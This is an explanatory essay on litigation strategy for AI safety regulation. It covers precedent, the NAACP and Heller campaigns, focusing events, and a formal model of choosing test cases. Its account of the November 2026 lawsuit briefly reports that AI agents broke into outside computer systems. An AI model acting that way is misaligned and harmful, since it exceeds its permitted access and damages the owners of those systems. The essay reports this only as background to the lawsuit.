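# Should AI safety advocates deliberately seek early test cases to shape regulation?

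## What test cases and policy windows are

Advocates who want governments to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide when to push for it. They can pick a lawsuit or a political fight now, while much of the law on AI is unsettled, and hope that an early win shapes what comes later. Or they can draft proposals, build support and wait for an accident that makes lawmakers willing to act. Both approaches are risky. An early loss can become law too, and a win can provoke a backlash, meaning a reaction that leaves the winners worse off than before on some measure. Waiting leaves the first rulings to whoever sues first, and the accident may do harm that no later law can repair.

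Advocates face this choice now, in December 2026. In November, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), four nonprofits asked a California judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or deploying new models. All five build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The suit followed a summer of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems. It also came days after Democrats, who have stressed the need to regulate AI, won back Congress in the midterm elections. Advocates with limited money and few lawyers can therefore seek regulation through both the courts and a new Congress, and can point to the alarming incidents in either.

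### How a ruling becomes law for other people

A court decides a dispute between the parties, but in common-law countries such as the United States and England, its decision can also govern other people's cases, because judges follow precedent, meaning earlier court rulings on the same question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* distinguishes following a precedent, which judges do when the later case is the same as the earlier one, from reasoning by analogy, which they do when the two are only similar. This distinction matters for a new technology because lawyers in the first AI case on some point can argue only by analogy from older cases about other things, while lawyers in the second have a precedent to rely on or try to avoid.

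A ruling's effect on later cases depends on which court made it. Trial courts hear the evidence and decide who wins. Appeal courts review those decisions for legal error, and their written opinions make most of the law. Precedents can be binding or persuasive, a distinction that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, explained in *Hart v. Massanari* (2001). Judges must follow a binding precedent even if they think the rule unwise, until a court with the power to overrule it does so. They should acknowledge a persuasive precedent but can decide differently. Federal trial rulings don't bind other judges, which the Ninth Circuit called a policy choice.

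Federal appeals courts usually sit in panels of three judges, and the first panel to publish an opinion on a question binds every trial court in its region and every later panel of its own court. Only the Supreme Court, or a larger group of the appeals court's judges sitting en banc, can undo the ruling. The *Hart* judges conceded that such a system "gives undue weight to the first case to raise a particular issue", whether or not the lawyers argued it well. The Supreme Court is unlikely to review any given ruling. Hellman noted in 2008 that it took fewer than eighty cases a year, so a panel's decision might stay binding for as long as the issue mattered to anyone.

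Advocates choose test cases mainly because three judges, working from facts and arguments that one side selected, can settle a question for tens of millions of people.

State courts have their own rules on precedent, and California's apply to the November suit, which the plaintiffs filed in a state trial court in San Francisco. *Gimme 5* (Shatz, 2008), a short guide for practicing lawyers, explains them. A published decision from any district of California's Court of Appeal binds every trial court in the state. It does not bind other appeal panels, and if two panels conflict, a trial judge may choose which to follow. Federal courts applying California law generally follow the state's appeal courts too. A first appellate ruling in California therefore gains wide effect quickly but is less secure than a first ruling in a federal circuit.

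Until a second panel disagrees, though, California's lower courts must follow the first ruling. In *Auto Equity Sales, Inc. v. Superior Court* (Peters, 1962), only one appeal decision had addressed a certain deadline for requesting a new trial, and a lower court refused to follow it because it thought the earlier judges had got the law wrong. The California Supreme Court held that the lower court had no power to refuse, whether or not the earlier decision was right, and declined to say whether it was.

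A group can spend years on a case and win it on appeal without setting a precedent. The *Hart* judges reported that their court published opinions in about 16 percent of the cases it decided, and decided the rest in rulings without precedential force. Even when a win does set a precedent, later lawyers can distinguish it, which means persuading a judge that it doesn't apply because the facts of the new case differ in a way that matters.

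Civil-law systems, which most of continental Europe and Latin America use, start from written codes instead. According to Georgetown Law Library's *French Legal Research Guide*, French judges decide each case by its relation to the code, and two cases on the same topic can end very differently. This traditional approach is changing. In *The Emergence of Binding Precedent in Brazil, China, France and Sweden*, Barioni, Fauvarque-Cosson and colleagues (2023) found that precedent was gaining force in all four countries, by different routes. Brazil has created several types of binding ruling, while China's top court gives selected decisions formal status as guiding cases. Sweden lets very few cases reach its supreme courts. France's highest court for private law takes about 30,000 cases a year and marks the important ones with a letter. Test cases are still less useful in France than in California,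 but they are more useful than they used to be.

### Test cases and the suits that resemble them

A test case is a lawsuit that someone brings or backs mainly to obtain a ruling that will govern later cases. Vose (1986) observed in *Test Case* that the US Supreme Court has never defined the term. Scholars treat test cases as a strategy that many interests use for different ends, and Vose traced it to *Fletcher v. Peck* in 1810. Opponents of reform have used it too. In 1917 David Clark, acting for southern cotton manufacturers, sought out a judge and a mill family for a suit against the new federal child labor law, and the Supreme Court struck the law down in *Hammer v. Dagenhart* the next year. AI companies can likewise choose test cases as readily as their critics can.

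A planned litigation campaign is a series of test cases that one group chooses and arranges to reach a legal goal. Lawyers also call this impact litigation or strategic litigation. The best-known American example is that of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), whose lawyers drew on earlier suits over whites-only primary elections and racial limits on home sales when they challenged school segregation in *Brown v. Board of Education*. The Berkman Klein Center's *Impact Litigation for Safe AI* (2026), a notice for a talk at Harvard, described Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) as the first nonprofit to do impact litigation for the safe development of AI.

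In an ordinary damages suit, by contrast, the plaintiff wants money for an injury, and the case can end when the defendant pays, with no ruling on the law. One example is the first wrongful death case against an AI chatbot company, which Tech Justice Law filed on behalf of Megan Garcia in the fall of 2024, according to its *Ensuring AI Safety*. The two kinds of suit can overlap. In *Policy in Action*, the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, presents the suits it has helped launch against OpenAI, Character.AI and Google as attempts to set precedents for AI in general. If a defendant offers a generous settlement, a client who wants compensation has good reason to accept it, but a group that wants a ruling has good reason to hope the client refuses.

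A friend-of-the-court brief, or amicus brief, is a written argument from someone outside the case. According to Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta*, LASST and 28 scholars and civil society groups filed one in a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI challenging California's Assembly Bill 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. Those who file such a brief may influence the judges' reasoning, but they don't choose the plaintiff, the facts, the court or the timing.

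Advocates can limit the damage from other people's cases. LASST gave this reason for looking into briefs on risky pathogen research. Plaintiffs had sued on the theory that the COVID-19 pandemic began in a laboratory, courts were dismissing the suits, and some of the opinions could make it much harder to hold anyone accountable later for even grossly irresponsible research. The same reasoning applies to AI and weakens the case for simply waiting, because a group that declines to sue can't stop other people's cases from shaping the law in the meantime.

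Anyone who sues needs standing, which means a sufficient injury or interest of their own. The nonprofits in the November suit, for example, say they had to divert resources from other planned work to address the threatened harms from the companies' models, ABC News reported. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they seek an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) that would halt work on new models. Judges can also grant a preliminary injunction, which lasts only while the case is pending. xAI asked for one against Assembly Bill 2013, and a federal trial court refused.

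A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right common to the public, such as health or safety. A factory that poisons a town's water supply commits one. The November plaintiffs sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, but they argue something similar, alleging that the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property such as computer systems.

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. If Congress passed a statute that reserved all rules on AI training data to the federal government, California could no longer enforce Assembly Bill 2013, even if the state had successfully defended it in court. Victories under state law are therefore vulnerable to preemption, while federal statutes are not.

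### Focusing events and policy windows

The political scientist Thomas Birkland defines a focusing event as a sudden, rare and harmful event that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 is a standard example. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, shows that this definition leaves out COVID-19. The pandemic killed millions and took over the agenda of Congress, but it came on slowly and experts had expected something like it. Writers on AI safety more often speak of a warning shot, an alarming event short of catastrophe that might move people to act. The two ideas overlap, but some events fit only one. A catastrophe can be a focusing event but is too severe to be a warning shot. A worrying laboratory result could serve as a warning shot, but it would not be a focusing event if only specialists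 noticed it.

A policy window is a short period in which a proposal has an unusually good chance of becoming law. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, for example, Congress ended a long deadlock and passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. John Kingdon, the political scientist who developed the idea in 1984, described three mostly independent streams: the problems that compete for policymakers' attention, the proposals that experts and officials have worked out, and politics, meaning elections, interest groups and the public mood. A window opens when the three meet, and an accident, an election or an energetic advocate can bring them together.

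Accidents often fail to open a policy window. Birkland wrote of *potential* focusing events because nobody can know beforehand which ones will matter. DeLeo and colleagues cite research that single events tend not to open windows, and that windows open more often after experience of a problem has accumulated. In *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, Signé (2026) draws on Birkland's work to list some conditions that help: existing public interest in the subject, clarity about what caused the harm, and organized groups ready to mobilize. Signé also reviews later work that separates getting a proposal onto the agenda from passing it. Attention to a problem may get a proposal onto the agenda, but someone must then assemble the votes, and many proposals fail at that stage.

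### Three strategies

The first strategy is a chosen lawsuit. It needs a plaintiff with standing and some existing law that a judge can apply, but no legislative majority, which makes it attractive to a small movement. The main danger is losing in a published appellate opinion, since a loss at trial binds only the parties. Some organizers care more about the attention than the ruling. Supporters of women's suffrage lost *Minor v. Happersett* in 1875 and two other cases, but Vose credited the publicity with reviving their organization.

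Advocates can instead fight over a bill or an election. They pick a state, provision or candidate they think they can win with and hope that others copy the result. Legislators can write detailed rules and fund an agency to enforce them, which judges seldom can. They can also repeal what they passed. A defeated bill sets no precedent, and its sponsors can bring it back the next year. Signé describes a version of this strategy called "salami tactics," in which advocates break a large reform into small steps and win them one at a time.

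The third strategy is prepared waiting. Advocates draft the statute, gather the evidence, recruit allies and then move when a window opens. Signé warns that windows can close before workable solutions have enough evidence behind them, which is the argument for preparing early. The weaknesses are that advocates can't control the timing and that the strategy depends on harm large enough to get attention but small enough to recover from.

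A group can pursue all of them together. Political scientists use the term "venue shopping" for moving an issue between courts and legislatures, or between local and national government, in search of a more sympathetic audience. LASST has worked in several venues. Its president, Tyler Whitmer, co-wrote open letters to two state attorneys general about OpenAI's restructuring, wrote a friend-of-the-court brief in an early case about AI agents, and is one of the lawyers on the November complaint. That complaint mixes approaches, since it is a deliberately chosen lawsuit that opens with the summer's incidents.

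Combining lawsuits with lobbying costs money and can also weaken the advocates' arguments. Plaintiffs who tell a judge that existing law already forbids what the companies do will find it harder to convince Congress that a new law is urgent, and the companies' lawyers can quote either statement in the other forum.

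## How litigation campaigns choose plaintiffs, courts and the order of cases

A group that decides to bring a test case has to choose the legal question, the plaintiff, the facts, the court, the remedy and the timing, and should know before it files which case it would bring next. In *Some Legacies of Brown v. Board of Education*, the legal historian Mark Tushnet (2004) says he thinks the standard account of how campaigns do this was wrong from the start, even for the NAACP's campaign against segregated schools, which later campaigns took as their model. In that account, the lawyers look for a plaintiff with a sympathetic story and facts that raise exactly the question the campaign has reached. If they lose at trial, they appeal and hope for a reversal that governs many other cases. If they win, they expect the other side to appeal, which gives them the same opportunity.

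### How the NAACP came to sue over schools

The NAACP's lawyers had to start from a bad precedent. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the Supreme Court upheld a Louisiana law that segregated railway cars, and states relied on its "separate but equal" rule to segregate schools. *Plessy* was itself a test case. According to *Before Brown* (Linder, 2000), a New Orleans committee wanted someone who looked white, as Homer Plessy did, because it thought judges might sympathize more.

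Funders had much influence on the choice of schools. In 1929 a committee of the American Fund for Public Service, a small left-wing foundation usually called the Garland Fund, proposed giving the NAACP about $300,000 for lawsuits over schools, voting, railways and juries. The directors approved $100,000 the next year, by six votes to five. Then the stock market crash shrank the Fund's assets, and the planners dropped one subject after another until only education remained. The NAACP ended up with barely $30,000, according to *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History* (Witt, 2022).

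Francis (2019) argues in *The Price of Civil Rights* that the Fund captured the NAACP's agenda and turned it away from fighting lynching. Francis reviewed the NAACP's board minutes from 1911 to 1940 and found that racial violence was the leading subject every year until 1931, after which education rose sharply. The letters are stronger evidence than these counts, because when Walter White of the NAACP sent in a draft of the plan that followed suggestions from the Fund's treasurer, he wrote that he had "no pride of authorship." Witt answers that NAACP leaders had themselves pressed the Fund to support black schooling as a way to strengthen black workers, and that the Fund had already tried strikes and union organizing for a decade with little success. Both accounts could be right, since White plainly wrote to someone else's outline but may still have thought that school suits were worth bringing.

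The NAACP used the first of the money to hire Nathan Margold, a New York lawyer, for three months. Margold advised against suing for equal spending, which was the obvious claim because *Plessy* required equality and southern states spent far less on black pupils. Witt explains that every district would have needed its own expensive trial over its budget, and that officials could have gone back to the old spending as soon as the lawyers left. Margold proposed to challenge segregation as the states practiced it, with schools that were both separate and unequal, and to leave aside whether truly equal separate schools would be lawful. States would then have to spend much more on black schools or let all children attend the same ones.

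### Why the campaign began with graduate schools

Charles Hamilton Houston, who took charge of the legal work in the mid-1930s, kept Margold's goal but moved the first suits from public schools to law schools and other graduate programs. The American Federation of Teachers' history *NAACP v. Jim Crow* gives his reasons. A school board could defend an inferior black school by arguing that it served different needs or that its older building was good enough, and the NAACP would have had to disprove such claims one at a time. A state with a white law school and no black one had no comparable defense. There were few such schools, so one victory would affect a whole state. Judges had also attended law school and could see what a bad one lacked.

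A ruling on graduate schools would also provoke less political backlash than one on primary schools, because few white families had a child in graduate school and the students were adults. The plaintiffs had less to lose, too. A black teacher who sued for equal pay could expect to lose a job in the middle of the Depression, while a law school applicant usually had no such job at stake.

Houston also needed lawyers. Linder reports that Houston had found only 487 black lawyers in the South in a survey in the late 1920s, and he didn't trust the average white southern lawyer to fight for equal rights. As vice-dean of Howard University's law school, he lengthened the school year and raised standards, and his students, including Thurgood Marshall, later argued many of the cases.

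### From Murray to Brown

Houston and Marshall brought *Murray v. Pearson* (1936) in Maryland's state courts. Their client, Donald Murray, was an Amherst graduate. The University of Maryland's law school had rejected him in a letter that gave race as the reason, so the state could not argue that he was unqualified. Maryland pointed instead to a new fund for black students who went to professional school out of state. The fund could pay for only 50 scholarships of $200, and 380 people had already asked for applications. Maryland's highest court found that this was not equal treatment and ordered the law school to admit Murray. But the judges relied on the particular facts and did not rule out a better scholarship program. Because the state did not appeal to the US Supreme Court, the NAACP's precedent bound only Maryland.

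*Missouri ex rel. Gaines v. Canada* (1938) raised the same question in the Supreme Court. Missouri also paid black students to study law elsewhere, and the Court held that a state offering legal education to whites had to offer it to black residents within its own borders. The ruling ended the scholarship defense nationwide but let states comply by opening separate law schools. The NAACP's staff had doubted that Lloyd Gaines was a suitable plaintiff, according to Sims's (1989) review of Tushnet's book *The NAACP's Legal Strategy Against Segregated Education, 1925-1950*. Their doubts proved justified when Gaines disappeared after the ruling and his lawyers couldn't enforce it.

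The next case therefore had to be about whether a separate school could ever be equal. Heman Sweatt, a letter carrier, applied to the University of Texas law school in 1946. Texas first offered him two rented rooms in Houston with two part-time instructors and no library, and later a basement in Austin. Marshall used the trial to build a record for the appeal. Some of the evidence was easy to measure, such as the white school's 850 students, 16 full-time professors and more than 65,000 books. He also called experts to testify about benefits that more funding could not provide, such as classroom discussion with a broad mix of students. In *Sweatt v. Painter* (1950) the Supreme Court unanimously ordered the university to admit Sweatt, and it gave more weight to reputation, alumni and standing in the community than to books and buildings. On the same day, in *McLaurin v. Oklahoma State Regents*,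 the Court ruled for a black graduate student whom the University of Oklahoma had admitted but made to sit apart from the white students.

Marshall had asked the Court in *Sweatt* to overrule *Plessy*, while also offering a narrower ground for ruling in his client's favor. The justices chose the narrower ground and left *Plessy* standing, but a state could hardly meet its "separate but equal" standard in graduate education any longer, because a new, separate law school can't have old and powerful alumni.

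Weeks later Marshall met with 43 other lawyers and 14 leaders of NAACP branches, and they resolved that all future education suits would attack segregation itself. Some members objected because the suits for equal facilities were finally producing results. Tushnet found that Marshall had favored the direct attack since 1945 but had put off the decision because it would have split the organization. By 1950 the federal government had filed a brief on the NAACP's side in *Sweatt*. The lawyers could still argue as a fallback that the black schools were unequal in fact, so losing on the main question would not necessarily have ended the campaign.

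The NAACP's lawyers sued in several places so that one stubborn judge or odd set of facts could not defeat them. In Clarendon County, South Carolina, officials spent $179 a year on each white pupil and $43 on each black one, which showed how unequal segregated schools could be. Topeka, Kansas, was useful because its black and white elementary schools were roughly equal, so a judge could not avoid the constitutional question by ordering the city to repair a building. At the trials, psychologists testified that segregation itself harmed black children. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Supreme Court held unanimously that separate schools are inherently unequal, although southern officials resisted the ruling for years.

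### How much of this the lawyers planned

Tushnet disputes that the NAACP's campaign followed a sequence of steps designed in 1931. In his book, as Sims quotes it, he concluded that the NAACP attacked "targets of opportunity" and that chance and personality had a large part in what followed. The lawyers seldom had several attractive plaintiffs to choose from, because few people would risk harassment or the loss of a job. They filed many early suits in Maryland, Virginia and North Carolina because those states were easy for them to reach. School boards settled some of the teachers' pay cases, so those produced no ruling. The lawyers did turn down some weak cases, including one for a medical school applicant in North Carolina who had scored very poorly on the aptitude test.

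Robert Carter, an NAACP staff lawyer from the mid-1940s and later a federal judge, reviewed Tushnet's *The NAACP's Legal Strategy Against Segregated Education, 1925-1950* in 1988. He thought Tushnet had relied too heavily on the surviving letters, since nobody kept a record of the staff's discussions. Carter described a "cohesive, unitary course" from Margold to Marshall. He also objected that Tushnet had mixed in the teachers' pay suits, which never attacked segregation.

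Carter and Tushnet disagree less than they seem to. Carter is convincing about the goal, which hardly changed in twenty years, and about the staff's preparation. The NAACP had already tested its argument against segregation in a friend-of-the-court brief in a California case about Mexican American pupils before it put experts on the stand at Sweatt's trial. Tushnet is convincing about the individual cases, because nobody in 1931 could have planned on Maryland's decision not to appeal or on Gaines's disappearance. But the lawyers knew which ruling they needed next, so they could recognize a useful client when one came along.

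### A small team and a bigger rival in Heller

The lawyers in *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008) came closer to the theory. They wanted the Supreme Court to hold that the Second Amendment protects an individual's right to own a gun, regardless of service in a militia. None of them worked for the National Rifle Association (NRA), the main gun-rights group. Robert Levy, a scholar at the libertarian Cato Institute, paid for the case and was one of its three lawyers, so his account of the NRA in *Anatomy of a Lawsuit* (Levy, 2008) is that of an interested party.

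Levy and his colleagues filed in February 2003 because the view that the Second Amendment protects an individual right had gained support. Several prominent liberal law professors had come to accept it, as had the Justice Department under John Ashcroft. In 2001 a federal appeals court had agreed for the first time, in *United States v. Emerson*, though it upheld the gun law before it. *Emerson* also led defense lawyers across the country to raise the Second Amendment in criminal cases. If Levy's team waited, the Supreme Court might first take up the question in the prosecution of an accused murderer or drug dealer.

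The lawyers chose Washington, D.C., for its law and its courts. The city banned nearly all handguns and required residents to keep rifles and shotguns at home unloaded and disassembled or locked, so the lawyers could win a ruling on the basic right by asking only for a working gun in the home. They made no claim about carrying guns in public and raised no other legal issue. Washington is also a federal district, which let them avoid the unsettled question of whether the Second Amendment binds the states. Its federal appeals court had not yet taken a position on the right, while nearly all the others had rejected it. A win there would create a conflict between courts, which the Supreme Court often steps in to resolve.

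They considered dozens of people as plaintiffs and interviewed some of them. They wanted law-abiding residents of different ages, races and occupations who feared for their safety at home and could talk to reporters. They chose three men and three women. The lead plaintiff, Shelly Parker, had organized her neighbors against drug dealers, one of whom had tried to break into her house while threatening to kill her.

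The courts dismissed Parker and four of the others for lack of standing, because none of them had tried to register a gun and been refused. Only Dick Heller, a security officer, had done so, and his application kept the case alive. Levy's team had planned the case with unusual care, but the application was not their idea. Heller had applied in July 2002, seven months before the suit, on the advice of an acquaintance who ran a small foundation, and the team learned of it afterward.

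The NRA had advised them not to sue. It feared that they might win on appeal and then lose before the Supreme Court, which would be worse than having no case. Levy thought a loss would do little harm, since federal appeals courts covering 47 states had already rejected the right and 44 states protected gun ownership under their own laws. He understated the risk, because a later Supreme Court could easily have corrected the appeals courts but would have been much slower to overrule itself. The plaintiffs eventually won by only five votes to four, so the NRA's fear was reasonable.

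Two months after Levy's team decided to go ahead, the NRA backed another suit, *Seegars v. Ashcroft*, in the same court and asked for the two cases to be combined. Levy's side spent three months defeating that request. A different judge decided *Seegars* first, and the appeals court put Levy's case on hold until it had ruled on *Seegars*, which it threw out because none of the plaintiffs had applied to register a gun. The delay may have helped Levy, who had hoped new appointments would make the Supreme Court more favorable to his side and believed they did. An NRA spokesman, defending its record, told the ABA Journal in *A Shot at the Second Amendment* that it had been involved in the issue longer than anyone else. Once Levy's case reached the Supreme Court, the NRA became a valuable ally and helped gather the signatures of 55 senators and 250 representatives for a supporting brief.

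Within weeks of the ruling, Heller returned to court with NRA lawyers to challenge the city's new gun regulations (NRA 2008). Other plaintiffs, including the NRA, litigated whether the right also binds the states, a question Levy had avoided by suing in Washington. In 2010 the Supreme Court held in a case from Chicago that it does.

### Money, years and other people's lawsuits

Neither campaign was rich. Tushnet writes that the NAACP's members, its plaintiffs and their communities paid for most of the school litigation, and that foundations contributed a small part. Carter puts the Garland Fund's share at only about $20,000. Levy's colleague Clark Neily worked on *Heller* without pay, and Alan Gura, who argued the case, worked for what Levy called subsistence wages. Levy turned down money from gun-rights groups because he wanted full control and did not want the press to treat the suit as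 the gun lobby's.

The campaigns differed far more in how long they took. The NAACP needed about 23 years to get from Margold's report to *Brown*, while *Heller* took nearly five and a half years from filing to judgment. Levy's team could move faster because scholars had already made its argument respectable and the Justice Department had endorsed it. The team also needed only one ruling from one court, whereas the NAACP first had to train lawyers and then weaken *Plessy* case by case.

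Both groups struggled to control other litigants. The NAACP's strategists thought California offered a better chance of defeating racial restrictions on home sales, but some lawyers in Michigan and Missouri ignored their plans and brought challenges in their own states. Tushnet says it took Marshall serious political effort to regain control. In the 1960s, an outsider reached the Supreme Court before the lawyers campaigning against the death penalty, with a case about juries that excluded opponents of capital punishment. The campaign's lawyers feared he would lose on the harder of his two arguments, so they filed a friend-of-the-court brief asking the justices to leave that argument for later. The justices did so, which annoyed the outsider.

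Conservative legal groups later used this kind of intervention as a cheaper strategy. They waited for private clients to sue, then supplied constitutional arguments or offered to take over once the Supreme Court had agreed to hear a case. Joining late saves a group the cost of suits that settle or fail along the way and lets it see the facts before committing, but it doesn't help with a question that nobody else has raised.

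### Bell's objection

Lawyers who choose clients to advance a cause may neglect what the clients themselves want. Derrick Bell, who had supervised hundreds of school desegregation cases, described this ethical problem in *Serving Two Masters* (1976). By then civil rights lawyers were asking judges for plans that balanced the number of black and white pupils in each school. Many black parents cared more about whether their children were learning, and some doubted that busing them to hostile schools would help. Bell argued that the lawyers had put their own and their funders' commitment to integration ahead of what those parents wanted. Class actions made this easier because a few named plaintiffs could represent every black child in a city for decades.

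Some of the tension predated *Brown*. In 1951 black students in Prince Edward County, Virginia, went on strike for a better high school. The NAACP's lawyers agreed to represent them, but only in a suit to end segregation. The students and their families accepted, though it isn't clear what other lawyers they could have found.

Tushnet's research partly answers Bell. He concluded that the NAACP's lawyers could not have imposed their decisions on clients and had no need to, because people willing to face that much danger were strong-willed idealists who shared the goal. Carter, however, insisted that the national staff set the agenda and led the local branches to it. Tushnet was also writing about the years up to 1950, when plaintiffs volunteered for a fight they understood. Bell's complaint is strongest for the later class actions, in which most of the people affected had never chosen a lawyer.

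Lawyers also have a professional duty to make any argument that would get the client what they want, unless the client agrees otherwise. The death penalty lawyers accepted rulings that spared a prisoner on some minor ground and did nothing for the campaign. In *Heller*, the lawyers put the campaign first. While the case was pending, the NRA lobbied Congress to repeal Washington's handgun ban. Repeal would have let Heller keep his gun at home but also ended the lawsuit, so Levy's team worked successfully to stop the bill. Heller was committed to the cause and may well have approved, but a client who only wanted protection from a violent neighbor would have had good reason to object.

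A more recent answer is to change who instructs the lawyers. *Movement Lawyering* (Cummings, 2017) describes lawyers who represent organized groups of activists and follow those groups' decisions, so that the people with a stake in the cause choose the strategy. This suits a campaign whose clients are already organized. But organizations have their own majorities and donors, and a parent who wanted better teaching more than racial balance might have found the local NAACP branch as hard to persuade as its lawyers.

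## A mathematical model of choosing cases

The lawyers behind *Brown* and *Heller* chose cases by judgment, and often had to work with whichever client came along. In *A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation*, Dutz, Shao and colleagues (2025) ask which cases a litigator should choose if the best choice could be calculated. They model lower courts as a computer program that learns from examples, and the litigator as someone who picks the examples. They admit that a model this simple may have no lessons for real American courts. The model is still useful because it replaces loose advice about picking good cases with claims that anyone can check, and makes their assumptions explicit.

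### The model

A high court decides every case by a fixed rule, f∗, which assigns a win or a loss to each possible set of facts. Lower courts don't know f∗, so they infer their own rule, f, from the high court's past rulings alone, using some method A that never contradicts a precedent. The litigator wants lower courts to follow a rule g. The litigator knows both f∗ and A, values winning a case only for the precedent it sets, and brings cases to the high court to make f as close to g as possible.

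Let H stand for the existing precedents, L for the ones the litigator adds, and D for the mix of future cases the litigator cares about. The litigator chooses L to minimize

E[1{g(x) ≠ f(x)}], where x comes from D and f = A(H ∪ L).

The term in square brackets equals 1 if lower courts decide case x differently from how the litigator wants, and 0 otherwise. Its average, E, is therefore the share of future cases decided contrary to the litigator's wishes. In most versions of the model, the litigator must choose from a limited pool of cases, because nobody can sue over a hypothetical injury.

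### A worked example

Suppose every case falls on a line from 0 (very weak) to 1 (very strong), with future cases spread evenly along it. Lower courts decide each case the same way as the nearest precedent. The high court rules for plaintiffs whose cases are at 0.60 or above, and it has already ruled against a plaintiff whose case was at 0.38. Advocates want plaintiffs to win at 0.50 or above. These numbers are illustrative.

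While the loss at 0.38 is the only precedent, lower courts copy it and every plaintiff loses. The advocates then bring a case at 0.62 and win. Lower courts now follow whichever ruling is closer, so the boundary between losing and winning falls halfway between the two, at 0.50. This rule is more favorable to the advocates than the high court's own, because a plaintiff at 0.55 will win in the lower courts but would have lost in the high court.

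Now suppose an ally brings a case at 0.58, which looks almost as strong, and loses. The boundary rises to 0.60. The advocates can bring more cases, but the high court won't rule for anyone below 0.60, and the loss at 0.58 still stands. The best they can still do is win a case at exactly 0.60, which lowers the boundary to 0.59, and no later case can lower it further.

| High court rulings so far | Lower courts' boundary | Future cases decided wrongly, for the advocates |
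|---|---|---|
| Loss at 0.38 | None (every plaintiff loses) | 50% |
| Plus a win at 0.62 | 0.50 | 0% |
| Plus the ally's loss at 0.58 | 0.60 | 10% |
| Plus a later win at 0.60 | 0.59 | 9% |

The example suggests that advocates should bring the weakest case they can win. If they had started with a very strong case at 0.90, the boundary would have been set at 0.64, which is worse for plaintiffs than the high court's rule. That mistake is easy to repair, since a later win at 0.62 would bring the boundary down to 0.50. But the ally's loss lasts as long as the high court keeps its rule.

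### Four observations about planning

Dutz and colleagues show that a litigator can gain from bringing a case that is certain to lose. Suppose there are no precedents, and lower courts let every plaintiff win. The litigator wants plaintiffs to lose except in the strongest 5 percent of cases, and the high court takes the opposite view of every case. If the litigator brings one of those strongest cases, the plaintiff loses. Lower courts then rule against every plaintiff, and the share of cases decided wrongly, in the litigator's view, drops from 95 percent to 5. The situation is contrived, and the result doesn't help the advocates in the worked example, where another loss can only raise the boundary or leave it unchanged. Plaintiffs who want more liability than lower courts allow can't use this result to justify a hopeless suit, though they may have other reasons to bring one, such as publicity.

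Choosing each case only for its immediate effect can do irreversible harm. Suppose again that lower courts start by ruling for every plaintiff, but that the high court requires 0.80 and the litigator wants 0.60. Any loss will make lower courts reject everyone, which cuts wrong decisions from 60 percent to 40 percent, so a loss at 0.55 has the same immediate benefit as one at 0.40. But after a loss at 0.40, a win at 0.80 would move the boundary to 0.60, whereas after a loss at 0.55 the boundary can never go below 0.675.

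Looking one step ahead and choosing the best pair of cases is not enough either. Suppose the line represents the size of the company a plaintiff sues, and the high court and the litigator agree that small and large companies should be liable while the middle third should be exempt. Lower courts hold everyone liable. Three cases, one from the center of each third, would teach them the exemption. Two rulings can create only one boundary, so a pair of cases could at best move the lower courts' errors from the middle third to an outer third. A litigator who checked only pairs would therefore find no improvement and never sue.

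A good plan may also make things worse before it makes them better. Suppose the existing precedents are a loss at 0 and a win at 1, so lower courts rule for plaintiffs from 0.50 up. The high court and the litigator agree with this rule except between 0.80 and 0.90, where they think plaintiffs should lose. Lower courts therefore get only 10 percent of cases wrong, and any single new case would raise that figure. A loss at 0.85, for example, raises it to 32.5 percent because lower courts apply the exception far too widely. Adding a win at 0.75 then lowers it to 15 percent, a further loss at 0.25 lowers it to 2.5 percent, and a final win at 0.95 lowers it to zero. In the model, the litigator can count on bringing all four cases, but real advocates might lose their funding after the first.

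When cases lie on a line, Dutz and colleagues find the best plan efficiently by working through the available cases from left to right and recording, for each one, the fewest wrong decisions possible if it is the rightmost case chosen. This works because adding a case on the right changes nothing to the left of the midpoint between it and the chosen case nearest to it. With 40 available cases, there are more than a trillion possible combinations, but the method takes only on the order of 1,600 calculations because the number of calculations grows with the square of the number of cases.

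### Cases that differ in several ways

Judges usually weigh more than one feature of a case. In an AI case, they might consider how severe the harm was and how easily the company could have foreseen it, which makes each case a point on a plane instead of a line. With d features, each case is a point in d dimensions. Dutz and colleagues assume that lower courts then separate wins from losses with a straight line, or a flat surface in higher dimensions, placed as far as possible from the nearest case on either side. Machine learning researchers call this method a support vector machine. Only the rulings closest to the boundary affect its position.

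If the litigator's goal is achievable, two cases are enough to achieve it, however many features a case has. The litigator wins one and loses the other. The two cases lie on opposite sides of the desired boundary, equally far from it, and no older precedent is closer to it.

Whether a litigator can achieve a goal depends on the high court's rule and the existing precedents. If the litigator wants courts to weigh the features differently, say by giving more importance to foreseeability, the boundary tilts, and the tilt must be less than 90 degrees. There must also be no precedents where the two rules disagree or exactly on the desired boundary. If the litigator accepts the high court's weights but wants a lower threshold, no precedent may be closer to the desired boundary than the high court's boundary is. In the worked example, the advocates want a lower threshold. The high court's boundary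 is 0.10 from their desired boundary and the old loss is 0.12 away, so they can reach the goal. After the ally's loss, which is only 0.08 away, they no longer can.

The result that two cases are enough assumes that the litigator can bring any case imaginable. With a limited pool, there may be no combination of cases that reaches the goal, but if there is one, the litigator never needs more than d+1 cases. The NAACP's lawyers had to choose from a limited pool.

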